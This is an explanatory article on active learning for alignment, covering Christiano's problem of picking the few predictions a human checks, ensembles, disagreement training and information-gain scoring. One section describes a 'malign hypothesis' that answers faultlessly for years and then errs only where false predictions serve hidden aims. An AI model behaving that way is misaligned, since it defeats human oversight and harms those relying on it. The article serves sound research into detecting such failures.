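# Choosing the situations where one human judgement rules out a wrong model soonest

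## Many predictions and few human judgements

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the system helps choose which examples a human labels. It exists because there is often more data than people have time to label. For example, a hospital may hold a million scans and have one radiologist with an hour to spare. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes an active learner as one that keeps a set of hypotheses that are plausible given the labels so far, and requests further labels that will rule some of them out.

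The technique is also useful in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Suppose a system acts on its predictions of what a human would say or want. Several rules for predicting the human may fit every answer collected so far, and one of them may be badly wrong in a rare situation. Nobody has time to check every prediction, so the aim is to find a situation where the rules predict different answers, ask the human about it early, and drop the wrong rule before the system has used it to make many decisions.

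Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed this as an open mathematical problem in his essay *Active Learning for Opaque, Powerful Predictors*, which Taylor and colleagues date to 3 January 2016. A shorter companion post refers readers to the essay for details, so it presumably came out at the same time or a little later. Both use "AI control" for what most people now call alignment.

### One picture that separates two rules

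An old story about a neural network gives a simple example of the difficulty. An army wants software that can spot enemy tanks hiding in a forest. Its staff photograph the tanks on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy ones. The network learns to sort the photographs without a mistake, but it has only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

The story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict one another. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, and in others under clouds. In the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's version, the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. The story probably began as a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. But the fault does occur. Taylor and colleagues pass on an account from Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning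 researcher whose laboratory once trained a classifier to tell kinds of bug apart on microscope slides. It did remarkably well, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed because the staff had made the slides for different bugs on different days.

The tank story may not be true, but it makes a simple example for calculation. The network is a **predictor**, a system that gives probabilities for how a human would answer a question, here "Does this picture show a tank?" A **hypothesis** is one complete rule for predicting those answers. Two hypotheses fit all the photographs, "yes if there is a tank" and "yes if it is sunny". The predictor gives each a **weight**, the probability that it is the right rule. The designers want the predictor to act on the tank rule, so that is the intended hypothesis and the sunny rule is an unintended one.

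Brightness is the simpler idea, so suppose the sunny rule starts with a weight of 0.9 and the tank rule with 0.1. Each rule gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.99. The staff could add a thousand pictures of tanks in sunshine without changing the weights, because the human would say yes to each one and both rules give "yes" the same probability.

The two rules disagree about a picture of a tank under cloud. The tank rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the sunny rule gives it 0.01, so the predictor's probability for "yes" is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108. The human says yes. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that answer, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The tank rule's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.099/0.108, or about 0.92. A single **judgement**, one answer from a human to one chosen question, has made the tank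 rule more probable than the sunny rule. A picture of the empty forest in sunshine would have worked as well.

**Log loss** measures how little probability the predictor gave to the answer that occurred. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, in bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1024 gives a loss of 10 bits. On the cloudy tank, the predictor's loss is 3.2 bits, whereas a predictor using the tank rule alone would have had a loss of about 0.01 bits.

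The tank rule started with a tenth of the weight, so the predictor assigns any run of answers at least a tenth of the probability that the tank rule assigns it. The predictor's total log loss can therefore never exceed the tank rule's by more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and one well-chosen picture has already added nearly that much.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, calls a case like this an inductive ambiguity. More than one simple concept fits the data, though one may be much simpler than the rest, and someone has to find out which one the user meant. Taylor and colleagues take the name from a 2014 research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and put detecting such cases automatically first among their eight research topics.

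Yudkowsky also points out that a learner wastes its questions if it assumes its first rule is roughly right and asks only about borderline cases. For the sunny rule, those are random fields of pixels at middling brightness. The human sees no tank in any of them and says no each time, so the learner concludes that only very bright pictures count, which is a more precise version of the wrong boundary. The tank under cloud is informative because it is plainly a tank and plainly not sunny, so the two rules give confident and opposite answers.

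### A system steered by predicted behaviour

Christiano came to the problem from a family of proposals he called counterfactual oversight, in which predictions of human behaviour direct what a system does. For example, before the system sends an email, it predicts whether its overseer would approve if someone asked her, and it acts on that prediction. Someone actually asks her only rarely, and her answer then becomes training data. This takes little human time, but the system acts mostly on predictions that nobody has compared with an answer.

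A better prediction algorithm does not fully cure this. Even an ideal predictor will make errors, as Christiano observes, since past observations do not in general settle what the next one will be. He saw two ways in which the errors could do serious damage:

- The predictor may go on predicting badly in situations that people never or very rarely check, so that nothing corrects it.
- A small number of bad predictions may be enough for a catastrophe.

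Christiano thought the first danger much more important and fundamental, and put the second aside until someone had dealt with the first. He hoped that a good method of finding informative questions would eventually also find the dangerous ones before a failure could be catastrophic. That order of work is reasonable, but a solution to his problem is judged by how few bad days it allows, and a low number would be worth little if nobody could recover from the first.

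Christiano's extreme case is a predictor general enough to consider strange explanations of its own data. One explanation is that the world is as it appears and the answers come from a human at a desk. Another is that the observations come from a simulation, and whatever controls the simulation has its own aims. It could supply faultless answers for years and depart from them only in the few situations where a false prediction would serve those aims. The errors of a **malign hypothesis** like this one occur where they do the most harm, whereas ordinary mistakes can occur anywhere. Christiano called the case exotic and considered worst-case guarantees worth having even without it.

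If each explanation starts with half the weight, judgements collected outside the few chosen situations leave the weights unchanged, however many the human provides, because both hypotheses predict the same answers there. In a chosen situation, for instance, the intended hypothesis assigns probability 1 to "no" and the simulation hypothesis assigns probability 1 to "yes". When the human says no, the weight of the simulation hypothesis drops to zero. The predictor had assigned probability one half to "no", so it loses 1 bit, which is the most excess loss that a starting weight of one half allows. The first judgement in a chosen situation therefore eliminates the unintended hypothesis, but every decision the system makes before then carries the risk.

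### The formal problem

In Christiano's version, the system answers N = 100,000 questions each day by predicting what a human would say, and the human has time to answer exactly one of them. A **bad day** is one on which at least one prediction is not acceptably good. The aim is to choose the questions for the human so that there are as few bad days as possible.

Christiano defines "acceptably good" in terms of log loss. He assumes that some prediction rule, which he names GoodEnough, makes acceptable predictions. Any predictor whose expected log loss over the day is within 1 bit of GoodEnough's is then acceptable too. He also assumes that, over any sequence of judgements, the total log loss of the predictor in use exceeds GoodEnough's by at most R = 10 bits. The argument about the tank rule shows that a predictor meets this condition if it starts with at least 1/1024 of its weight on GoodEnough.

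The other terms mostly favour the designers. The questions come independently from the same distribution every day. The designers need not train on one of the day's 100,000 questions and may take one from anywhere, including from the predictor itself. They may change the prediction procedure in any feasible way, and may assume that the predictor can forecast its own future answers. Christiano suggests picturing the predictor as Solomonoff induction with an added ability to reason about worlds that contain the predictor. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that weighs every computer program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. GoodEnough would be a physical model of the human and the surroundings. Nobody could build such a predictor, but Christiano starts there because a method that works for it may also work under more modest assumptions.

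He required the method to work even when an adversary places the predictor's errors, which rules out any argument based on what data are usually like. He knew of no earlier work that directly addressed this combination. Most results with worst-case guarantees relied on very strong assumptions about the rule to be learned, for example that it compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

A forum reply, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, simplifies the problem further. One of n predictors is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which is the good one. The task is to imitate the human almost as well as the good predictor would.

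The least realistic of these conditions is probably that the distribution of questions stays the same. Taylor and colleagues consider assumptions of that kind far too strong for general use, because a system's own behaviour can change the data it encounters. For example, the Soviets may start to disguise their tanks once they learn that a tank classifier is in use. A solution to Christiano's problem would not remove this difficulty.

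### What random checking costs

The simplest method is to ask the human one of the day's questions, picked at random. The number of human judgements it needs follows from the definitions in a few steps.

Write d₁, d₂, …, d_N for the amounts by which the predictor's expected log loss exceeds GoodEnough's on each of the day's questions. On a bad day these add up to at least 1 bit, since with a smaller total the day would have been good. A question drawn at random therefore shows an average excess of at least 1/N bit, or one hundred-thousandth of a bit. After B bad days the judged questions have contributed at least B/N bits on average. The total can never pass R, so

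B/N ≤ R, and hence B ≤ N·R = 100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000.

A million days is more than 2,700 years. The calculation ignores the possibility of a predictor doing better than GoodEnough on good days and building up a lead that offsets its bad ones. If GoodEnough gives the true probabilities, no predictor can build up such a lead on average.

The figure is an upper limit, but with the two equally weighted hypotheses, random checking can take that long on average. Suppose that exactly one of each day's 100,000 questions separates the intended hypothesis from the simulation. R is 1 bit here, so the limit is 100,000 bad days. Someone who knew which question to check would rule out the simulation on the first day. A random check has one chance in 100,000 of hitting that question, so the average wait is 100,000 days, equal to the limit. That is about 274 years, in which the system answers ten billion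 questions. After a year of daily random checks, the chance that the simulation hypothesis still has its original weight is 99.6%.

Hiring more people shortens the wait only in proportion to the number of judgements they make. Ten random judgements a day would cut the average wait to about 27 years, and a hundred a day would cut it to just under three. Choosing the question well shortens the wait as much as a hundred-thousandfold increase in staff. Someone who has to find the question first can't get all of that reduction. Christiano guesses that no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days in the worst case. He asks how close anyone can come to that figure with an **opaque predictor**, meaning one where people can read the output but not its separate hypotheses.

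A second version of the problem shows why he most wanted a limit that does not grow with N. If a user asks how many 100-bit prime numbers there are, a human working on this might ask the system how many begin with 10, and a human working on that might ask about 100 and 101, and so on. There is a possible question for every string of up to 100 bits, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ in all. The predictor might give an absurdly large number for the primes that begin with 100100. If it can also predict that it will give this number, it will predict that a human who relies on it gets too high a total for 10010, then for 1001, and eventually for the user's question. The user then gets a wrong answer because of an error on a question that no human has ever been asked.

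Random checking won't work at that scale. Christiano expected this version to be harder to formalise and to solve, and he accepted that a proof of impossibility would be a real challenge to his plan to build a system's answers from its answers to smaller questions.

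## Obtaining rival hypotheses that can be compared

In the tank example, both rules were already written down. In practice, training a network gives the designers only one rule, and its confident answer about a cloudy tank doesn't show that another rule fits the photographs equally well. The designers need at least two hypotheses that fit the labelled data but give different answers elsewhere before they can look for an informative question.

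### Lists written in words

The simplest method is to write out the hypotheses and give each a weight. Anyone can then inspect them, and Bayes' rule can update the weights. But someone has to think of the hypotheses first. Staff who photographed tanks only in sunshine had presumably not considered that a network might learn the weather.

A language model can now draft the rival hypotheses. *HyperTrace* (2026), a method for adapting a chatbot to one user, keeps a set of weighted descriptions of what the user may prefer. The language model revises or replaces each description in light of the user's latest choice. It also scores the candidate responses according to each description, and a fixed formula raises the weight of the descriptions that best predict the choice. Resampling then keeps the better-supported descriptions.

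The list can contain either complete user profiles, each with a probability, or separate preferences, each with an independent probability. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses both forms, and in each case a language model reads the list and proposes one clarifying question. Separate preferences are compact, since ten probabilities describe 1,024 possible users. But they can't express that a user wants either tea or coffee and never both, which complete profiles can. If each drink has a probability of one half, independence gives a probability of one quarter to a user who wants both.

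Some methods give each hypothesis a score that is not a probability. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), a language model rates the support for each hypothesis from 1 to 5 and is instructed to treat every hypothesis as tentative. These ratings are useful for writing a reply, but they must be converted into probabilities before they can be updated with Bayes' rule.

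A person can read two written hypotheses and see where their predictions would differ. For example, "prefers short answers" and "prefers answers without jargon" give different predictions about a short answer full of jargon. But a sentence is not a complete rule, so the language model has to work out what it implies for each question, and it may do so badly. Also, any explanation the model doesn't write down gets no weight.

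### Ensembles

An **ensemble** is a group of models that learn the same task. The usual way to make one is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Many settings of a network's internal numbers fit the same labels, and different starting points may lead to different settings. The models then agree on the training data but may disagree elsewhere.

*RewardUQ* (2026) reviews this practice for reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's responses by how much a human would like them. Ensembles are the most common way to represent uncertainty in these models, and the spread of the members' scores measures that uncertainty. Some researchers also train each member on a different random sample of the data.

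Training ten large networks takes about ten times as much compute as training one. A more efficient design keeps one large network, the backbone, and gives it many **heads**, small networks that each turn the backbone's internal summary of an input into an answer. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 heads on a language model with two billion parameters, which added only 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%.

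Heads on the same backbone may all learn the same function. To prevent this, Lee, Williams and colleagues pair each head with its own **prior network**, a random network that is never trained, and add the two outputs. Suppose a prior network adds 2 to the score of some training example. The head learns to subtract 2 there. On an unfamiliar example the prior network might add 3, which the head has not been trained to cancel. The members therefore tend to agree where there are training data and disagree elsewhere.

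### Networks built to represent uncertainty

Some doubt is worth a human's time and some isn't. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, give the example of a drawing that a network calls a rabbit with probability one half and a duck with probability one half. The drawing may be ambiguous, so that people will always split evenly over it. Or the network may not have learned what the drawing shows, and one person's answer would settle the matter. The probabilities for a single answer are the same in both cases. The difference appears in the network's predictions about two people who look at the same drawing:

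| Reason for the doubt | Both say rabbit | Both say duck | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawing is ambiguous | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The network lacks data | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

An **epistemic neural network** can represent this difference. It takes an extra input, the index z. With z fixed, the network is one complete hypothesis, and with z drawn at random, it is a weighted collection of them. Its joint prediction for two answers is

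P(y₁, y₂) = average over z of P(y₁ | x₁, z) × P(y₂ | x₂, z).

If the network's answers vary with the index z, it can learn from a judgement. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes an ordinary ensemble of K networks as the special case in which z is a whole number from 1 to K.

Osband and colleagues also introduce a version that needs less compute, the epinet, which is a small network attached to a large one. Its output depends on z and is added to the large network's output. The epinet combines a trained part with a fixed prior network. On a standard image-recognition task, it made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

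They also prove that a predictor can have a low expected log loss on single questions and still support decisions no better than random guesses. A low joint log loss rules this out. Christiano's limit of R bits is a joint condition because it applies to the total loss over a sequence of judgements. If the predictor updates its weights by Bayes' rule after each answer, that total equals the log loss of its joint prediction for the whole sequence.

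*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to a language model with nine billion parameters. It adds 100 trainable heads and 100 prior networks to a reward model, increasing the model's size by well under 5%. The index selects one head and its prior network. Training updates to the heads leave the backbone unchanged.

In their example, before any training on human choices, the heads disagreed least over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most over the pair "positive" and "Neutral." The heads were still random, so this sensible pattern must have come from the backbone, which presumably represents the first two responses almost identically. If the backbone represented a sunny tank and a sunny forest identically, no head could tell them apart.

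### When every member makes the same mistake

An ensemble doesn't supply rival hypotheses if its members share a bias and agree on the wrong answer. Ten networks trained on the tank photographs would probably all learn brightness, because it is the easiest thing to learn. Each would give "no" a probability of about 0.99 for the picture of the tank under cloud. The spread between their predictions would be close to zero, so a designer who asks the human only about disputed pictures would never ask about this one.

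*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found shared bias of this kind in reward models. Its 25 models performed similarly on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Models from the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training on general text) agreed with each other much more than models from different runs. When one model ranked a response top, others from the same run also tended to overrate it. Fine-tuning one pretrained network several times therefore doesn't produce enough diversity.

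*RewardUQ* found that a model's size and starting point affected performance most, and recommends starting from a network already tuned to score responses. That probably makes every member of the ensemble more accurate, but the members also inherit the same mistakes.

### Training for disagreement

The alternative is to make disagreement part of the training. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a classifier of cows and camels as their example. All the labelled cows stand on grass and all the labelled camels on sand, so a network can learn the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, also uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will work, and these may include cows on sand. It trains several heads on one backbone at the same time, and minimises

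Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the rule that head i has learned, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

- **L_fit** is the head's average log loss on the labelled pictures. It makes every head a hypothesis that fits the data.
- **L_MI** is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures. Mutual information measures how much one prediction tells you about the other, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent.
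- **L_reg** measures how far the head's overall mix of answers on the unlabelled pictures departs from an expected mix, such as half cows and half camels.

Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by the animal and another by the background, each of the four combinations of answers occurs a quarter of the time. Knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both classify by the background have a mutual information of 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common answers.

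A head that always gives the opposite answer to the background head also scores 1 bit, because its answer can be worked out exactly from the background head's. It still relies on the background, which is why DivDis aims for independent heads rather than opposite ones.

Without the third term, a head could fit the labelled pictures and classify every unlabelled picture as a cow. L_MI would be zero, because a constant answer is independent of everything. The third term discourages this by penalising departures from the expected mix of labels.

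D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, does aim for opposition. It trains one network in the ordinary way and then a second, separate network, which must fit the same labels and pay a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty on each example is

−log[p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)],

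where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 5.7 bits. If one gives "cow" 0.99 and the other gives "camel" 0.99, it is only 0.03 bits. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train the two networks together, but found this unstable.

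D-BAT and DivDis need different unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often the unintended rule gives the right answer on the unlabelled examples. D-BAT worked best when that rule was always wrong, and DivDis worked best when it was right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other proportions. In a simple two-dimensional task where the unintended rule was right half the time, D-BAT's second rule was the first one reversed.

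A related method makes the models rely on different features from the start, such as shape for one and texture for another, and has each label pictures for the other. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) found that this can steer the models away from an unintended rule. The method assumes that some of the unlabelled pictures contradict the rule.

All of these methods need the rules to disagree often enough on the unlabelled data, which is a serious obstacle for Christiano's problem. Suppose a malign hypothesis disagrees with the intended one on one question in 100,000, and that yes and no are equally common. The mutual information between the two is about 0.9998 bits, which DivDis treats as almost complete agreement, so it would look for a different pair that disagrees on half of the questions. Benoit and colleagues note that both methods must fall to chance as the unintended rule approaches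 perfect agreement with the intended one on the unlabelled data. The designers would first need a set of questions on which the malign and intended hypotheses often disagree.

### Asking a network to defend the opposite answer

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, has suggested a way to test whether the data settle a particular question. The designers take an ordinary network and train a second one to give the opposite answer, presumably while still fitting the same data. They then compare how soon training settles down for each network, or how large the networks' internal numbers become. If the second network is nearly as easy to train, the data do not settle the question.

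The ordinary network outputs "no" for a tank under cloud, so the opposing network must output "yes". It can do this by learning to recognise tanks, which is only somewhat harder than learning brightness. For a tank in sunshine, the opposing network must output "no". Neither the tank rule nor the brightness rule gives that answer, so the network must learn an exception to everything else in the data, which should be harder. In Bayesian terms, the ease of training a network to give an answer is a proxy for the weight of the best hypothesis that gives that answer.

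The test is appealing because it doesn't depend on several networks happening to learn different rules. But large networks can fit even random labels, so they may learn a single exception easily, and the difference in effort may be too small to measure. Each question also needs its own training run, which is infeasible for 100,000 questions a day unless a method that needs less compute first selects a few. Kosoy offered the test as one of several ideas and said she was still far from a solution.

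### Planting a known wrong rule

The members of an ensemble can agree confidently because they are right or because they share a mistake, and their outputs look the same in both cases. A method's designers can test whether it produces shared mistakes by planting a wrong rule in the training data and checking whether any member avoids learning it.

Pagliardini and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that every 1 was pink, every 5 was orange and so on, which made colour and shape equally good guides to the label. The colours in the test images were random. A network trained in the ordinary way got about 12% of these images right, compared with 10% for guessing, so it had learned the colours. Designers of a new method can use an image such as a pink 5 to check whether any model in the ensemble uses the shape and whether the models disagree.

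They built other sets by joining a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a coat or dress, or of a car or truck. In a harder version, the unlabelled images showed other things, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. This version is more realistic because designers will seldom have unlabelled examples of exactly the situation that matters.

Passing such a test is weak evidence about a malign hypothesis. Random colours contradict the planted rule in most test images, and the designers knew what they had planted. A closer test would use a rule that differs from the intended one in, say, one image in 10,000, and would keep the rule secret from the people running the method.

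### Setting the weights

The obvious choice for an ensemble is to give all K members equal weight. If one of them is good enough, the predictor's excess log loss is then at most log₂ K bits. This is 2.3 bits for five written hypotheses and 6.6 bits for 100 heads, both within Christiano's limit of 10.

When the members of an ensemble have equal weights, a rule's weight depends on how many members learn it. If 99 of 100 networks learn the brightness rule and one learns the tank rule, the tank rule has a weight of 0.01. This weight reflects how often training finds the rule, which may have little to do with how likely the rule is to be right. A DivDis network with one head for each rule gives the tank rule a weight of 0.5.

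After each judgement, the method of Lee, Williams and colleagues multiplies each head's weight by e^(−loss), using that head's loss, and then rescales the weights. If the loss is log loss with natural logarithms, this is exactly Bayes' rule. They prefer a loss with an upper limit, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, because under log loss a single mislabelled example can reduce a good head's weight almost to nothing.

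The safer loss needs more judgements. In the tank example, Bayes' rule put the tank rule ahead after one picture. With the 0-or-1 loss, each wrong answer multiplies the sunny rule's weight by 0.37 before rescaling, so the tank rule's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.23, then to 0.45, and passes one half only on the third picture.

### If the intended hypothesis is missing

**Realizability** is the assumption that the true rule is among the hypotheses considered. If it fails, no choice of weights on those hypotheses can correct for it. Benoit and colleagues point out that selecting among hypotheses in a later stage can't recover one that the earlier stage never found. They also saw no meaningful gain from training more than two hypotheses to disagree, so adding more may not help.

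The weights cannot show that every hypothesis on the list predicts badly, because they always add up to one. Suppose the list contains only "yes if it is sunny" and "yes if there are tracks in the mud", each with half the weight. The human sees a tank under cloud on dry ground and says yes. Both rules had given "no" a probability of 0.99, so their weights do not change. However, each rule has a high log loss of 6.6 bits, because it gave "yes" a probability of only 0.01. Designers should therefore record each hypothesis's loss as well as its weight. When all the losses are high, designers need new hypotheses, and a language model that rewrites its list as answers arrive, as in *HyperTrace*, may be able to supply some.

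But a method that selects only disputed questions would never have chosen that picture, since both rules gave the same answer for it. It is therefore worth asking the human some questions on which every hypothesis agrees.

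## Scoring a situation by what one answer would settle

Designers with a weighted list of hypotheses can score a question before anyone answers it, by using Bayes' rule to calculate how each possible answer would change the weights. A question is worth asking if its answer will probably change them a lot. Designers can measure this in several ways, but the simpler ones work properly only when every hypothesis predicts a definite answer to each question.

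### Counting votes

In query by committee, the human answers the question on which the hypotheses are most evenly divided. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained each committee member on the same labelled examples, so that it was a random choice from all the rules that fitted them. They then looked for an input that half the members labelled positive and half negative. They assumed that the true rule gives definite answers and that the learner can represent it.

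A simple example is high-low. Someone picks a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner proposes numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. Suppose the learner has narrowed the secret down to an interval of width 0.01. A number proposed at random has a 1% chance of landing inside the interval, and the learner already knows the answer for any number outside it. Proposing the midpoint halves the interval every time, so ten such questions shrink it about a thousandfold. The committee members are points scattered over the interval, so a number that divides them evenly is probably near the middle.

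The learner's error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of questions when they are chosen at random, but eventually falls exponentially when a committee chooses them. Seung and colleagues found the same for the perceptron, a very simple neural network, although early in training a committee of two did hardly better than random questions. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved more generally that, with a committee of two, the error falls exponentially if the information gained per question stays above some fixed positive amount.

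Seung and colleagues found each question by trying random inputs until the committee members disagreed. The search takes longer as the members improve, but it uses computer time rather than human time.

### Splitting the weight

A vote counts every member equally. If the hypotheses have unequal weights and each gives a definite yes or no, the designers can look for a question on which the "yes" hypotheses hold half of the total weight. This is generalised binary search. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, sets out the version with equal weights, and Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, describe the weighted one. Write h(x) = +1 if hypothesis h answers yes to question x and −1 if it answers no, and write w_h for its weight. The method asks the question with the smallest value of

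|Σ_h w_h h(x)|.

The value is 0 for an even split and 1 when all the hypotheses agree. The human's answer removes every hypothesis that predicted the other answer.

In an example from an online discussion of value learning, a system has four hypotheses about what a programmer wants: cancer is good, cancer is bad, QALYs are good, and QALYs are bad. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life in full health. The system first asks whether removing a tumour is good. "Cancer is bad" and "QALYs are good" predict yes, and the other two predict no. The programmer says yes, so two hypotheses remain. The system then asks whether killing everyone is good. "Cancer is bad" predicts yes, because dead people don't get cancer, and "QALYs are good" predicts no. The programmer says no, which leaves only "QALYs are good". Two is the fewest yes-or-no questions that can guarantee picking out one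 hypothesis from four.

The scores have to be recalculated after each answer. At the start, "Is giving someone cancer good?" would also have split the four hypotheses evenly, but after the tumour question it is useless because both remaining hypotheses predict no.

According to the source of the example, a list of hypotheses tends to be either hard to split evenly with single questions or not very general. These four hypotheses are easy to split because they are so crude. The method would also have ended with "QALYs are good" if the programmer had wanted something more complicated that happened to give the same two answers.

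### Expected information gain

A single human answer can rarely rule out a hypothesis with certainty. Under a realistic hypothesis, the overseer might approve an email with probability 0.95, so a "no" makes the hypothesis less likely without ruling it out. **Expected information gain** is a measure that handles such cases. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) developed it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

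It uses **entropy**, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no matter with probability p of yes, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the weights now, minus the average entropy of the weights once the human has answered:

gain(x) = H(weights) − average over answers y of H(weights after y).

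To use the formula in this form, a computer must update the weights for every candidate question and every possible answer. For 100,000 yes-or-no questions, that makes 200,000 updates. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged it into a form that needs only the present weights. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives "yes" a probability of pᵢ, then

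gain(x) = H(Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ) − Σᵢ wᵢH(pᵢ).

The first term is the uncertainty of the predictor's overall prediction. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the right hypothesis were known. The gain is high when the overall prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis makes a confident prediction, which happens only when those predictions contradict one another. Houlsby and colleagues named the method BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. *BALD-SAM* (2026) uses it to choose where the next mark should go in interactive image segmentation, in which a user's marks help a program outline an object.

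Take again the system that predicts whether its overseer would approve an email. Under one hypothesis she wants emails to be accurate, and under the other she wants them to bring in sales. Each has half the weight. The designers consider three questions:

- **Question A** is about an email that proposes Tuesday for a meeting. Neither hypothesis helps to predict whether Tuesday suits her, so both give "yes" 50%.
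- **Question B** is about an email that admits a fault in the product. The accuracy hypothesis gives "yes" 95% and the sales hypothesis gives it 5%.
- **Question C** is about an accurate but dull description of the product. The accuracy hypothesis gives "yes" 99% and the sales hypothesis gives it 60%.

| Question | Accuracy hypothesis | Sales hypothesis | Overall prediction | Entropy of overall prediction | Expected information gain |
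|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| C | 99% | 60% | 79.5% | 0.73 bits | 0.21 bits |

The predictor is equally unsure about A and B, so a designer who asks the human about whatever the predictor is least sure of can't tell them apart, and may use up a judgement on the meeting. For question B, the second term of the formula is H(0.95) = 0.29 bits, which leaves 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

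For question C, a "yes" is likely but would raise the weight of the accuracy hypothesis only from 0.5 to 0.62. A "no" would cut the weight to 0.02, nearly ruling the hypothesis out, but the predictor assigns that answer a probability of only about 0.2.

Counting votes also fails on C. Both hypotheses make "yes" the more likely answer, so the vote is unanimous and the question looks worthless. Votes can also make a poor question look good. If one hypothesis gave "yes" a probability of 51% and the other gave it 49%, their votes would split, but the expected gain would be 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues tested this weakness on artificial data with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between two classes. Vote counting and plain uncertainty both did badly there. On their other data sets the gap between methods was often small, probably because most of those labels contained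 little noise.

When every hypothesis gives definite answers, the second term of the formula is zero. The gain then depends only on how much of the weight predicts "yes", and it is greatest, at 1 bit, for an even split. So generalised binary search is a special case of expected information gain. If the members also have equal weights, vote counting gives the same ranking. Designers who use an ensemble with probabilistic predictions may as well calculate the gain, since it needs only the predictions they already have.

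The score is also connected to Christiano's limit on log loss, because it equals the predictor's expected excess log loss over the right hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses according to their weights. On question B, the predictor loses 1 bit whatever the overseer says, and the right hypothesis, whichever it is, loses 0.29 bits on average. The difference is 0.71 bits again. No term in this average can be negative. Therefore, if the intended hypothesis has weight w, and the predictor's expected loss on a question is d bits higher than that hypothesis's, the question scores at least w × d, so it can't score zero when the predictor is badly wrong.

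A question that separates the intended hypothesis from all the others can still score very little. Suppose the intended hypothesis has a weight of 1/1024 and every other hypothesis confidently predicts the opposite answer. The question scores only about 0.01 bits, because the predictor already assigns almost all its probability to one answer. A question that decides between two equally likely hypotheses about the overseer's favourite font would score 1 bit.

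### How close one-step choices come to the best plan

All of these methods are **greedy**, meaning they choose the question that looks best now without planning later ones. A full plan is a tree in which each answer determines the next question. Finding the tree with the fewest questions is NP-complete, as Nowak notes, so there is probably no efficient way to do it.

Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved that greedy splitting can't be too much worse. If the best plan needs Q* labels on average, the greedy method needs at most

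4 Q* ln(1/w_min),

where w_min is the smallest weight of any hypothesis. The averages are over which hypothesis turns out to be right, with each counted according to its weight.

For 100 equally weighted hypotheses, the greedy method needs at most about 18 times (4 ln 100) as many questions as the best plan. This guarantee is no help, because the best plan needs at least log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 questions on average, which puts the limit above 120, and any method that removes at least one hypothesis per question finishes within 99. The guarantee becomes useful with a million hypotheses. If the best plan needs about 20 questions, the greedy method needs at most about 1,100, whereas removing hypotheses one by one could take 999,999.

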